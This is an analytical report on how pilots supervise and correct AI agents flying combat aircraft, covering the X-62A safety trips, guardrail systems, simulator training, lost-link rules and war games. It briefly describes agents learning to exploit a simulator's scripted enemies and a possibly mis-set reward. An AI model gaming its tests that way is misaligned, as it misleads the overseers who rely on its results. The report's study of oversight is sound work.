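The results are classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. A Shield AI co-founder told The War Zone that the company's fighter agent wins 99.9 per cent of its engagements, but nobody outside the programme can compare that figure with the results in the air. Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, flew in the X-62A while an agent controlled it on 2 May 2024, after a series of tests that began in April.

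### Safety limits and how often pilots took over

In the simulator, the early agents had no rules about how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. Engineers added such rules before the dogfights took place in the air. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* lists two of the conditions for stopping a fight: going below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The company also expected its agent to win more than 90 per cent of the simulated fights it started with an advantage and to lose fewer than 10 per cent of those it started on the defensive.

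The X-62A has a protection system from the 1990s that works independently of the agent. The Air Current reports that the system monitors more than 200 limits. If the aircraft gets close to one, a "safety trip" disconnects the agent, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Air Force Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said things still look bad for a moment after a trip and then slowly improve. He trusted the trips enough to let "completely unproven robots" fly the aircraft, and the testers classed every flight as low risk.

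Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, said that pilots did not have to take over during the flights leading up to the dogfights. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reported that the safety pilots never used their switch to disconnect the agent during the dogfights either. A speaker in DARPA's video said that the agents broke no training rules.

That is good evidence that agents can dogfight within pilots' rules while a pilot watches, but weaker evidence about how often an agent needs correcting. Automatic trips also take control from the agent, and none of these accounts includes the number of trips. A pilot who knows that the trips will catch a dangerous manoeuvre can reasonably let the agent continue for longer, so the absence of takeovers is evidence about the whole safety system, not just the agent. Even if no flight needed a takeover,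 21 flights are too few to rule out a true rate of about one flight in eight. The software also kept changing, so the flights weren't 21 trials of the same agent.

Like the pilots in the L-29 trust experiments, the X-62A's safety pilots sat in the aircraft the agent was flying. They could disconnect the agent directly, and they were not under fire. The X-62A flights therefore can't show how soon an F-22 pilot would notice a fault in an FQ-44, or whether an order to stop would arrive in time.

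An FQ-44 also has no safety pilot to take control after a trip, so its software has to complete the recovery alone. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system of this kind that they tested on the X-62A in September 2024. It continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, at that moment. If the predicted path stays well within every limit, the system leaves the pilot's or agent's command alone. As the path gets closer to a limit, the system blends in more of the backup manoeuvre:

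applied command = (1 − λ) × desired command + λ × backup command

The value of λ runs from 0, which leaves the command unchanged, to 1, which replaces it completely. For example, if the aircraft is diving and must stay above 10,000 feet, λ stays at or near 0 when a recovery begun now would bottom out at 13,000 feet, but is close to 1 when it would bottom out at 10,100 feet.

In 14 tests over five flights, the system kept the aircraft within limits on g-force, altitude and location, even when the pilot tried to break them. A human pilot gave the commands in every test, but an agent might issue combinations of commands that no person would try. The prediction also depends on a mathematical model of the aircraft, so it could be wrong if battle damage changed how an FQ-44 flew.

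### Flying by day and retraining overnight

During the X-62A tests, engineers changed the software almost every day, updating it overnight and reprogramming the aircraft to fly the next morning, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. In remarks reported by C4ISRNET in July 2026, Kendall said that testers collected data during his own flight, ran a million simulations overnight to adjust the software and repeated the flight the following day. Across the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of code, or nearly 5,000 per flight.

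With this cycle, engineers can change the agent's behaviour the day after a pilot complains about it. The Air Force Research Laboratory valued it because researchers could apply a lesson within the same series of flights. Lockheed Martin similarly told The Aviationist (2026) that, during more recent X-62A tests of a missile-evasion agent, its engineers tested updates "in hours" and sent them to the aircraft in the field.

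*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) reports that training an agent for DARPA's programme could take years, whereas a team from the Air Force and MIT needed only six months to get a new type of agent into the air. Search, an Air Force test pilot, adds that each flight campaign involved dozens of organisations and months of detailed planning.

Overnight changes to the agent suit a test programme, where engineers and pilots talk every day and the X-62A's safety trips stay the same whatever the agent does. They would be harder to manage in an operational squadron, because each update can make pilots' knowledge of the agent out of date and may require new safety tests. An air force could retrain the agent every night but release a new version to squadrons only every few months, after its pilots had practised with it.

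### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how an agent behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the air. After the first X-62A flights, DARPA acknowledged some differences from the simulated results. Shield AI later said, for example, that pilots on early flights noticed its agent closing in too aggressively as it prepared to fire its gun, which made engagements difficult.

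An aircraft 900 metres behind its target and closing at 150 metres per second would reach it in six seconds. At 50 metres per second it would take eighteen, leaving more time to aim and to avoid overshooting or colliding. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that limits closing speed according to distance, so the agent slows down as it gets nearer. Engineers added the rule to the agent's training, and Shield AI says that precision and safety improved immediately but gives no figures.

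The company blames a mismatch between simulation and reality, but a badly chosen reward could also have caused the problem. Better physics would fix it if the simulator had made aiming too easy, but if the reward had put no value on a stable approach, the agent would have closed too fast even in a perfect simulator, and only someone who knew what a good approach looks like could have corrected it. Either way, a pilot had to see the agent fly before anyone knew the rule was missing.

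Some gaps between simulation and flight come from computer hardware. Pope and colleagues found that the same policy gave slightly different outputs on two types of computer chip, by about one part in a million. At fifty decisions a second, those differences grew large enough to reverse some wins and losses. The team reduced the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places. Such differences matter for the Air Force's plan to move agents between types of aircraft, because an agent that passed its tests on one computer may behave differently on another. Shield AI tests agents on the aircraft's own hardware before they fly.

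The X-62A flights did not test the largest gap between simulation and reality, which is imperfect sensor data. *Search* notes that the agents did not have to find their opponent with sensors, because the system supplied the opponent's data directly. Real radar can give ambiguous readings of range and speed, infrared cameras lose aircraft against a low-contrast sky, and warning receivers report threats that aren't there. The tests also had no jamming and no opponent trying to deceive the sensors.

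On the patrol, the FQ-44's agent would have to identify a radar return as a fighter, an airliner or a flock of birds before deciding how to manoeuvre. The X-62A's agents always flew against aircraft that someone else had already identified, so their flights are evidence only of how an agent flies in that situation. The Air Force has since ordered a radar for the X-62A, according to a company announcement reproduced by The Aviationist, so later tests may cover more of the task.

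### The Gripen E and the VENOM F-16s

In June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab announced that Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, had flown a Gripen E fighter with a safety pilot aboard. The first three flights took place between 28 May and 3 June and simulated missile engagements beyond visual range. The agent flew the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire. In the third flight, it faced a real Gripen D, and the team also switched off the data from outside command and control, which presumably made the agent rely more on the aircraft's own sensors.

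Long-range fights are more like what the FQ-44s would do on patrol than dogfights are. The division of work is similar too, since the agent manoeuvres and a person decides whether to fire. But the Gripen pilot supervised one aircraft from inside it, and a cue to fire doesn't show that the pilot has checked the target.

The latest American flights use ordinary F-16s that the Air Force has fitted with equipment that lets agents fly them, in a project called VENOM. The aircraft flew in June 2026 to check the new equipment, and an agent controlled one in flight in July, according to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). The pilot can change between human and agent control with a single switch, and the modification leaves the jet's core software unchanged (DARPA, 2026). Having several such aircraft will let testers fly agents together, which they couldn't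 do with a single X-62A. So far the flights have mainly shown that the equipment works, and neither organisation has reported results from a fight.

DARPA plans to use the VENOM aircraft in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, which succeeds the one that flew the X-62A. It covers fights beyond visual range between groups of aircraft, where agents will have incomplete and uncertain information. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about how combat agents will perform and whether people can trust them in war. DARPA expects the tests to lead to pilots commanding teams of uncrewed aircraft, but in the July flights each pilot sat in the aircraft the agent was flying.

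## Simulators shared by pilots and agents

A shared simulation environment puts pilots and the agents they will supervise into the same virtual battles, so that pilots can notice problems before the agents fly real jets and begin to learn how the agents behave. Shield AI's agent, for example, closed on its targets too fast until pilots watched it fly and suggested a limit. They might have noticed the problem earlier in a simulator. FLYING's *U.S. Air Force Launches Experimental Operations Unit* describes the aim as teaching combat drones "to play well with human pilots—and vice versa".

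Aligning pilots and agents means that the agent acts as good pilots think it should, and that pilots know what it will do. Either can happen without the other. For example, a pilot may know that an FQ-44 will chase any decoy it sees, or an agent may make excellent manoeuvres that nobody can anticipate.

### One cycle, step by step

In a hypothetical simulator session, the F-22 pilot flies with two simulated FQ-44s controlled by the agent that will later fly the real ones. The pilot orders them to hold a patrol line. Four minutes later, one leaves the line to chase a contact that is already flying away. The pilot cancels the chase and sends the aircraft back.

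The simulator records what the agent's sensors showed, what the agent did and what the pilot ordered instead. If the pilot had only rejected the chase, engineers would know that it was wrong but not what the agent should have done. A correction also gives them a better action for the same moment. In a full demonstration, the pilot would direct the aircraft through the whole fight. This would produce more examples but take longer, and many would cover moments the agent could already handle.

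Next, the pilot and the engineers work out why the agent left the line. Jensen, of the Experimental Operations Unit, says in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026) that aircrew in a debrief keep asking why until they find an error of perception, decision or execution. The agent may have misjudged the contact's heading, or judged it correctly but overvalued a kill, or tried to turn back too late. A bigger penalty for leaving the line would not fix the error if the agent had wrongly classed the contact as approaching.

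Jensen's unit found that it couldn't have a software engineer searching through code during a pilots' debrief. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built an AI assistant called ARCADE that takes in the mission plan and flight data and answers pilots' questions about them. It delivered a prototype to the unit in early July 2026. The laboratory acknowledges that hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, is a problem for ARCADE. A plausible but false explanation would lead engineers to repair the wrong fault and pilots to misunderstand the agent.

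The engineers then change the agent. If it learned by reinforcement learning, they can adjust its reward or add the pilot's corrections to its training data. The first CCAs may not need such retraining. Major General Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's force design director, said in January 2025 that the programme had turned out to need "simple autonomy, simple algorithms, a little bit of AI sprinkled in", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Kill More, Die Less’* (2025). A programmer can edit simple rules by hand, such as a limit on how far an aircraft may stray from its line.

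The new version has to fight the earlier battles again, because an agent that has learned never to leave its line may stay there even when a bomber passes just beyond it. The pilot then flies with it in different battles to learn when it will now give chase. Jensen would like to report a fault after a flight and have the corrected agent ready the next morning. The X-62A's engineers managed this during their tests, but he called it "a little ways off" for CCAs.

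### The simulators at Patuxent River and Nellis

Navy engineers at Patuxent River in Maryland built the Joint Simulation Environment, which combines cockpit simulators with domed screens and a detailed virtual battlefield. NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics* describes a demonstration there in which F-35 pilots directed several simulated CCAs from touchscreen tablets. NAVAIR says pilots can fly more sorties in this simulator in a week than on open-air ranges in a year. The extra sorties are a big help to anyone who needs to see an agent's rare faults. But NAVAIR gave no results from the demonstration, and the simulated aircraft were the Navy's planned CCAs, not the Air Force's FQ-42 or FQ-44.

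The Air Force has its own version at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where Navy engineers installed the core software (NAVAIR, *Navy advances development of Air Force’s new Joint Simulation Environment*, 2024). In February 2026, American and Australian personnel connected a simulator of the E-7A radar plane to it for the first time (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). Australia plans to let radar plane crews supervise its MQ-28s, so a connection like this could let a fighter pilot and a radar plane crew practise a handover in the same simulated battle.

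The Experimental Operations Unit is also at Nellis. Abordo (2025) wrote in *Experimental Operations Unit activated, accelerating Collaborative Combat Aircraft integration* that the unit would test its ideas in simulators and then verify the results by flying real aircraft.

The best public evidence that watching an agent in simulation changes how pilots supervise it is an anecdote from Colonel Helfrich of the Air Force. When pilots first helped design the CCA display, they wanted all the information and control over every small thing the aircraft did. After watching the agent perform "hundreds of times in the virtual environment", they asked to see less and gave broader orders. Helfrich told the Air & Space Forces Association panel that his team had expected this.

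The panel also heard that pilots' opinions reach the software companies, almost daily from Jensen's unit. But neither Helfrich nor Jensen described pilots' corrections going straight into an agent's training. Their accounts suggest that people pass the lessons from pilot to agent, and those people can misunderstand or omit some of the lessons.

### Kendall's account of the simulated battles

At a July 2026 discussion reported by C4ISRNET, former Air Force Secretary Kendall said that trust in CCAs has to build up over time. He thinks the best tool for learning to use them is man-in-the-loop simulation, in which real pilots in simulated cockpits fight a battle together, because it allows far more trials than flying does. He said that pilots with CCAs were "beating the crap out of the guys without them" and losing no crewed fighters.

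Kendall did not say how many battles there had been or when, who flew the enemy aircraft, or how many CCAs the winners lost. Zero losses among hundreds of crewed fighters would be impressive, but with only 20 fighters the true loss rate could still be as high as one in seven.

What the other side had also matters. A force with CCAs has more aircraft and probably more missiles, so one would expect it to win. At a third of an F-35's price each, eight CCAs cost about as much as 2.7 F-35s, so a fair opponent for four F-35s with eight CCAs would be six or seven F-35s. Kendall did not say whether the two sides were matched by cost.

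Even a fair victory would be weak evidence that supervision helped, because CCAs that drew the enemy's missiles would save crewed fighters even if the pilots supervising them could barely control them. Testers could check by repeating the battles with the same CCAs but letting nobody change their orders after take-off.

### Correcting a team of drones

Better documented evidence comes from much simpler simulations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-dimensional simulation in which five small drones defend an airport against one intruder. An agent's only choice at each step is which way to turn. Eleven people, most with no drone experience, first directed all five drones by clicking points on a map. Later they watched a trained agent fly the drones and stepped in when they thought it was going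 wrong.

The researchers kept 500 winning runs of each type and used them to help train new agents. An agent of this kind learns a score for each action in each situation. Training on a person's choice adds a penalty whenever another action scores too close to it:

penalty = highest value of (action's score + margin) − score of the person's action

The margin is 0 for the action the person chose and 0.8 for any other. If the agent scores a left turn at 0.6 and a right turn at 0.5, but the person turned right, the penalty is (0.6 + 0.8) − 0.5 = 0.9. The penalty falls to zero once the right turn scores at least 0.8 higher than the left. This penalty trains the agent to copy the person, even if the person was wrong, while the ordinary reward trains it to win.

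In the harder of two scenarios, people directing the drones themselves won 64 per cent of the time. An agent that trained alone needed thousands of practice runs to reach 80 per cent (the paper gives both 3,500 and more than 5,000). An agent given the corrected runs passed 80 per cent within 1,000 practice runs. Full demonstrations by people also helped, but no more than recordings of a trained agent did. Islam and colleagues think the corrected runs were effective because they took the drones through a wider range of positions than the other recordings did.

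The saving is smaller than it looks, because the 1,000 runs exclude the training of the agent that people corrected. Participants also found correcting less mentally demanding and less frustrating than directing all five drones, but they always did it second, after at least half an hour of practice. Because the researchers used only winning runs, they discarded sensible corrections that were followed by bad luck and kept poor ones from runs that happened to win. An air force that did the same would lose useful lessons, because pilots often learn most from the fights they lose.

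The study shows that novices' corrections can make an agent win more often. It did not test whether the novices got better at predicting the agent, which is the other part of alignment.

### Flying with agents in a military simulator

*Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss system in which people in a mock cockpit fly with or against AI agents. The researchers trained the agents to fly a simulated F-16, then connected them to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations use. Each agent has separate policies for attacking, getting behind an opponent and escaping, and a commander policy chooses among them.

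The agents won 80 per cent of simulated battles between teams of ten. Their opponents were programs that attacked, manoeuvred for position or fled with fixed probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 per cent, so the figure doesn't show how the agents would do against people. Selmonaj and colleagues report no results with human players, so they have shown only that the connection works so far. They plan to collect feedback from pilots and train agents to imitate them.

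The connection also lets VR-Forces, instead of the simulator in which the agent trained, calculate how the aircraft moves. The agent then has to fly an aircraft that behaves slightly differently from the one it trained on, so engineers can look for signs of a sim-to-real gap without flying a real aircraft.

An agent that fights well may still unnerve the pilot next to it. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2024), in *Loyal Wingman Assessment*, propose five measures of whether an uncrewed wingman's flying feels natural and comfortable:

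- average squared velocity
- average squared acceleration
- average squared jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes
- the smallest distance between the wingman and the pilot's aircraft
- how often the wingman comes too close or approaches too fast

They would compare the first three with levels typical of human pilots in the same type of aircraft. To check the measures, they propose that military pilots fly patrols in a Brazilian simulator and then fill in questionnaires, but they have published no results.

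Some of the measures would need adjusting for combat. A wingman should score badly for jerk when it is dodging a missile. For early trials, Dantas and colleagues suggest counting anything within half a nautical mile (about 900 metres) as too close, which would flag ordinary close formation flying. Pilot comfort is worth measuring because a nervous pilot will keep checking the wingman, but it is not evidence that the agent's decisions are good, since smooth flying alone might make a pilot feel safe.

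### Learning the simulator's mistakes

Pilots and agents trained in the same simulator may agree because both have learned something false from it. In Islam and colleagues' simulator, communication is perfect and instant. Pilots who practised with such a link would learn that a late order still works. If the real link had a two-second delay, an FQ-44 flying at 250 metres per second would travel half a kilometre before it received the order. More practice in the same simulator would make the pilots more confident in their timing without correcting it.

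Engineers can vary the delay, weather and sensor quality between simulated battles so that neither side relies on a single value. This helps only with errors in the conditions they thought to vary, and other errors will show up only in flight, if at all. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes a "critical need" to validate simulations with live data. Helfrich said that the agents had behaved in flight as they had in simulation, although engineers were still learning how to account for wind.

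That is encouraging for basic flying. Test flights can correct a simulator's model of the wind or the data link, but its model of a Chinese missile depends on intelligence. If that intelligence is wrong, both pilots and agents will train against an inaccurate model of the missile.

### Learning to approve

The pilots who asked to see less may have had good reason to trust the agent, but they may also have stopped checking it. A rising approval rate is consistent with either explanation. If an agent makes 1,000 proposals and 50 are bad, a careful pilot might reject 30 of the bad ones and approve 97 per cent of the total. A pilot who has stopped paying attention and rejects only 5 approves 99.5 per cent, although the agent is no better. If engineers train the agent on the second pilot's decisions, it will learn from 45 bad proposals marked as good.

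Simulators allow remedies that are too dangerous in the air. Instructors can plant faults without warning and record which ones pilots catch. They can also occasionally hide the agent's proposal until the pilot has decided, then compare the two. This gives engineers independent judgements to train on and gives pilots practice in deciding for themselves.

Pilots know that instructors plant faults in simulators, so they will probably look harder for them than they would on a quiet patrol. Planting faults rarely would reduce this problem but would require many more hours in the simulator.

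### Software updates and predictable enemies

What pilots learn about an agent in the simulator holds only until the agent is updated or replaced with another supplier's. Asked how the Air Force would train people to keep up with changes to the agents, Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands its Warfare Center, said, "We're not there yet". Jensen wants the tablet to be as easy to use as a smartphone, which needs no manual. That would help pilots give orders, but the same button may produce different behaviour after the agent changes.

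Pilots could retrain after each update to the agent, and a simulator can make this quicker. Engineers could run the old and new versions of the agent through 10,000 recorded situations and find, say, 200 in which they act differently. Pilots could then fly the 20 most dangerous instead of repeating the whole course. This would miss changes in situations that nobody had recorded, so pilots would still need some ordinary practice.

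The simulator also has to be updated along with the crewed fighter, or pilots could practise with a new agent and an outdated version of their own jet. DOT&E criticised the supply of "F-35 In-a-Box" units, which testers need to evaluate the F-35 in the Joint Simulation Environment. The programme had contracted for only one delivery after a forthcoming software release, which the office called "unacceptable".

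Pilots and agents can also learn to exploit enemies controlled by a script. If simulated fighters always turn away when fired at from long range, both will learn to fire early and will keep winning until the script changes. A real opponent would notice the pattern and let them waste their missiles. The best remedy is to have experienced pilots fly the enemy aircraft, but this is expensive and there are too few of them for millions of training battles. Self-play gives agents an opponent that improves, but not necessarily one that fights like a foreign air force.

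Testers can withhold some enemies and scenarios from both the pilots and the engineers until the final test. If a team wins in practice but loses the final test, it has probably learned to beat only the enemies and scenarios it practised against. Even a team that wins both may rely on tactics that work only because of the simulator's errors, since the final test takes place in the same simulator.

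### Measuring whether the two sides are aligned

A direct test is to freeze an unfamiliar battle and ask the pilot what the FQ-44 will do next. The raw score can mislead. If the aircraft holds its line 80 per cent of the time, someone who always answers "hold" will be right 80 per cent of the time without knowing anything else about the agent. A fairer measure is how much of the remaining gap the pilot closes:

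predictive skill = (pilot's accuracy − accuracy of the obvious guess) ÷ (1 − accuracy of the obvious guess)

A pilot who scores 96 per cent in familiar battles has a skill of (0.96 − 0.80) ÷ 0.20 = 0.8. If the same pilot scores 84 per cent in unfamiliar battles, where "hold" is still right 80 per cent of the time, skill drops to 0.2, which means the pilot has mostly memorised the practice battles. Testers would need plenty of questions, because with only 50, luck could move the 84 per cent by about 10 points either way.

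Gu, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, suggest testing whether people understand an agent's failures too. Their work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory supplied the idea behind ARCADE. They have so far only described the experiment, in which people would build a house with an agent in the video game Minecraft while researchers secretly disturbed what the agent perceived, decided or did. Participants would then try to work out why the agent had behaved oddly. Some would use a debriefing tool between rounds and others would not.

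Software might also detect misalignment during a mission. *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (2021) describes a method that uses team members' actions to infer whether they have different ideas of how to carry out a task. In simulated tasks, it detected more than 75 per cent of such cases. A cockpit version would also need a low rate of false alarms.

None of these tests shows whether the agent's action was right. To judge that, testers could show the same frozen battles to experienced pilots who have never flown with the agent and ask what the FQ-44 should do. Pilots who trained with the agent may have come to accept its habits. If they approve of a manoeuvre that most of the other pilots would stop, the testers need to find out whether the training taught them something the others don't know or made their judgement worse.

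## War games on who should command the aircraft

The US Air Force began by assuming that a pilot should supervise CCAs, as CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* explains. The crew of a radar plane could supervise them instead, or the staff of an air operations centre, the headquarters that plans and runs an air campaign. Much of the public evidence on who should supervise comes from hypothetical wars, in which analysts or players say how they would use aircraft that no air force yet has in large numbers.

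### Cockpit or command centre

In CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center* (2024), Benjamin Jensen and three American colonels work through three campaigns in a fictional war against an equally strong enemy. Nobody played the enemy, so this is scenario analysis rather than a war game. They think the choice of supervisor depends on the mission. A pilot can react at once to sudden changes in a fight, while staff in a command centre can see the whole campaign and send aircraft where they matter most. The last column of the table partly applies this general trade-off to each mission.

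| Mission | Who would direct the CCAs | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping an area for enemy fighters | The pilot leading the flight | Quick response to surprises | Harder to move the CCAs to another fight |
| Defending a large area against aircraft and missiles | A radar plane or command centre | Coordination with ships and ground-based missiles | Slower response in each fight |
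| Striking supply lines | A command centre | Timing with other forces' missile strikes | Slower response to changes at the target |
| Searching for and attacking mobile ground forces | The pilot leading the flight | Freedom to change targets in the air | More work for the pilot |
| Supporting troops in battle | A controller on the ground with the troops | Knowledge of the ground battle | Less say for the commander of the whole campaign |

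In one example, two F-35s with four CCAs each meet more enemy aircraft than they expected. The flight leader orders the CCAs to jam and harass the enemy while the F-35s pull back and regroup. In another, a command centre learns that enemy fighters are heading for a valuable support aircraft hundreds of miles away. It takes the CCAs from a flight of F-35s and sends them to help, and the F-35s continue their mission at greater risk.

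The F-22 pilot's patrol is a defensive mission to keep hostile aircraft out of an area, so by CSIS's reasoning a radar plane or command centre should direct the two FQ-44s. But when a hostile fighter arrives, the patrol becomes the kind of fight that CSIS would leave to the pilot, so control would have to pass to the pilot just as the fight begins.

CSIS also assumes that both sides can still support their forces from space, which makes it seem more feasible for a distant headquarters to direct aircraft at the front. The Air Force is trying to make such headquarters faster, but speed doesn't help if jamming stops an order from reaching the aircraft. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Air Force ran an experiment in November 2025 in which AI sped up battle management.

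### Mission command

Jensen and the colonels want to base control of CCAs on mission command, in which a commander states the intent and leaves the method to the subordinate. The idea dates from the nineteenth century, and American air forces adapted it in 1962 as "centralized command and decentralized execution". Commanders delegate the method because headquarters can't foresee everything a subordinate will meet, and because waiting for new orders wastes time. Both reasons apply to an FQ-44 at least as strongly as to a pilot.

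But mission command also relies on limits that the order doesn't state. Suppose a commander tells a pilot to keep hostile aircraft away from a tanker until three o'clock. The pilot doesn't need to be told not to chase a retreating fighter into a neutral country, or to stop standing guard if the tanker lands early. An agent has such limits only if engineers put them into its rules or its training. Heron's dogfighting agent, for example, had no training in pilots' safety rules.

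The commander could write the limits down: stay within 80 kilometres of the tanker, never cross the border, and stop when the tanker lands. But if the tanker loses an engine and diverts to an airfield across the border, the agent cannot stay within 80 kilometres of it without crossing the border. A human pilot would ask which limit mattered more, or work it out from the reasons for them. The agent can choose between them only if someone has ranked the limits beforehand.

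A software subordinate won't break a clear limit out of fear or ambition, and testers can give it the same order thousands of times to see what it does. The part of mission command that leaves the method to the subordinate therefore carries over fairly well, but the shared understanding does not. CSIS suggests a narrower approach, in which the pilot assigns the CCAs "preconstructed mission sets". The pilot then chooses from plans that other people wrote, and the agent can use its initiative only within those plans.

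### What the Mitchell Institute's players wanted

The Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank, has run a series of games about CCAs. *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024) describes one played in July 2023. Three teams from the Air Force and the defence industry planned air operations to defend Taiwan in 2030, while China experts played the other side. The teams could choose from ten imaginary CCA designs, priced from about $2 million to more than $40 million.

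For the first two days of the war, the three teams asked for 562 CCAs, 402 of them a cheap, expendable type armed with air-to-air missiles. All three sent CCAs ahead of the crewed fighters as decoys, jammers, sensors and missile carriers, so that Chinese forces would give away their positions and waste missiles. In the next two weeks, they relied more on reusable CCAs that flew with fighters. One team sent eight with four F-22s and sixteen with eight F-35s, matching Kendall's planning figure of two CCAs per fighter.

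That team's first wave included 110 of the expendable CCAs, which were to search for targets and attack them after human controllers had reviewed their sensor data. Gunzinger and colleagues call this "human-on-the-loop", using the label as loosely as Anderson does.

With two missiles each, the 110 aircraft could take 220 shots. If one controller spent 20 seconds reviewing the data for each shot, the reviews would take 73 minutes. Five controllers working without a break would need about 15 minutes. The team debated at length whether to let the CCAs "go autonomous" instead, meaning that they would search an area until they found a target or the enemy shot them down.

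In both 2022 and 2023, the organisers told players to expect heavy jamming of long-range radio near the Taiwan Strait. The 2022 players asked for the highest possible level of autonomy, while a similar group in 2023 asked for "just enough". Gunzinger and colleagues suggest that the request changed because people had come to understand autonomy better. Cost may also have mattered, since some players argued that less autonomy would make the aircraft quicker and cheaper to develop. Others thought that a 50-mile line-of-sight link would be enough for most CCAs if one or two in each group carried longer-range radios.

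Players in a 2024 logistics exercise moved further from the Air Force's plan to tether CCAs to an F-22. According to Gunzinger's *Logistics While Under Attack* (2025), they wanted large numbers of cheap CCAs that could operate independently or support fighters but were "not controlled closely by their pilots".

The people behind these games have a stake in the answer. The Mitchell Institute is an affiliate of the Air & Space Forces Association, and the players included employees of defence companies. Curtis Wilson and "Otis" Winkler led two of the three teams in 2024. Mitchell Institute's *Research Report Release* (2024) lists speakers at the launch of the earlier report, including a Curtis Wilson of General Atomics, which builds the FQ-42, and a Robert Winkler of the drone maker Kratos. The institute says it doesn't promote particular companies or systems.

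The 2023 players did reject the two most expensive designs, saying the Air Force would do better to buy more F-35s. But the organisers had set out to explore how large numbers of CCAs could help, so the game was a weak test of whether they would. Gunzinger and colleagues also recommend that the Pentagon speed up policies allowing CCAs to attack some targets without a person in the loop. The game shows why planners would want this, but it provides no evidence that an agent could tell those targets from others.

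### Planning for a lost link

If jamming cuts the F-22 pilot's link to one of the FQ-44s, the law limits which attacks the aircraft may continue, but people have to plan the rest of its behaviour before take-off. They must decide how long an interruption has to last before the link counts as lost, because brief ones are normal. At 250 metres per second, the aircraft flies 2.5 kilometres in ten seconds and 15 kilometres in a minute. Once the link counts as lost, the aircraft could carry on patrolling, fly to a point where the link is likely to work again, or go home.

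An enemy who learns how the FQ-44 responds to losing its link can exploit that response. If every aircraft goes home, the enemy can clear the patrol line by jamming, without firing a missile. If the aircraft instead gets more freedom to attack, the enemy can use jamming to trigger its least supervised behaviour, perhaps when airliners are nearby. A sensible compromise might be to let it patrol and track contacts for a few minutes under its existing approvals, then withdraw to a meeting point.

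The commander and the pilot would need to settle at least these points:

- how long a silence counts as a lost link
- how long the aircraft continues its task, and where it goes afterwards
- which approvals to attack stay valid, and until when
- how far it may leave its area to avoid a missile
- how much fuel it must keep for the return, and which route it takes, so that friendly missile crews expect it
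- whose orders it obeys when the link comes back

The F-22 pilot and a radar plane's crew might both regain contact with the agent. If it obeys whichever message arrives last, a delayed order to attack could replace a newer order to hold fire. Each order therefore needs a time stamp, and one supervisor needs priority.

### What the next supervisor has to know

CSIS's example of the threatened support aircraft involves a handover as well as a change of task. If the support aircraft is 480 kilometres away, the CCAs need 32 minutes to reach it. The new supervisor's display can show their position, fuel and remaining missiles. The supervisor also needs to know which contacts the agent has dismissed and whether the previous pilot saw the agent do anything odd.

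Old instructions are a bigger danger. An approval to attack any fighter in the sweep area made sense where no friendly aircraft were flying, but around a support aircraft it could lead the CCAs to attack that aircraft's escorts. The lost-link plan may also send the CCAs back to a meeting point that is now hundreds of kilometres away.

One safeguard would be to cancel all attack approvals at a handover unless the new supervisor renews them. This would interrupt an attack if control changed hands during a fight, so the supervisors should complete the handover before contact with the enemy if they can. Both should also confirm the handover, because otherwise the first may stop watching before the second has started.

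### Escalation

The choice of supervisor also affects how a crisis develops. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a game in which China faced the United States and its allies in East Asia and both sides had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan published an account of the moves.

China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, and the American players couldn't make sense of the move. The blockade failed, and China turned to submarine attacks that sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths, and China fired missiles at their fleets.

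RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. But in the Japanese account, misunderstanding and the perception that attacking uncrewed targets would have few consequences seem to have mattered more than speed. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. At one point the Americans and Japanese made their ships' missile defences fully autonomous during an exercise, and China merely watched. An enemy pilot likewise can't see whether an FQ-44 needs permission to fire.

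According to the Sasakawa account, RAND considers escalation least likely when people make the decisions and most of the forces in the field are machines, and most likely when machines make the decisions and most of the forces are people. Two FQ-44s commanded by an F-22 pilot are close to the safer arrangement, but the side that used it in the game left the initiative to China.

Other games support part of this. Erik Lin-Greenberg gave national security practitioners a crisis in which someone shoots down an American aircraft, and varied at random whether it had a crew. According to a summary by The Forge, an Australian defence site, he found that drones have a stabilising effect because losing one provokes a milder response. But commanders may also shoot at drones more readily. If losing a drone were a quarter as likely to bring serious retaliation as losing a crewed aircraft, such retaliation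 would fall by a quarter if the enemy shot down drones three times as often as crewed aircraft, but rise by a quarter if it shot them down five times as often.

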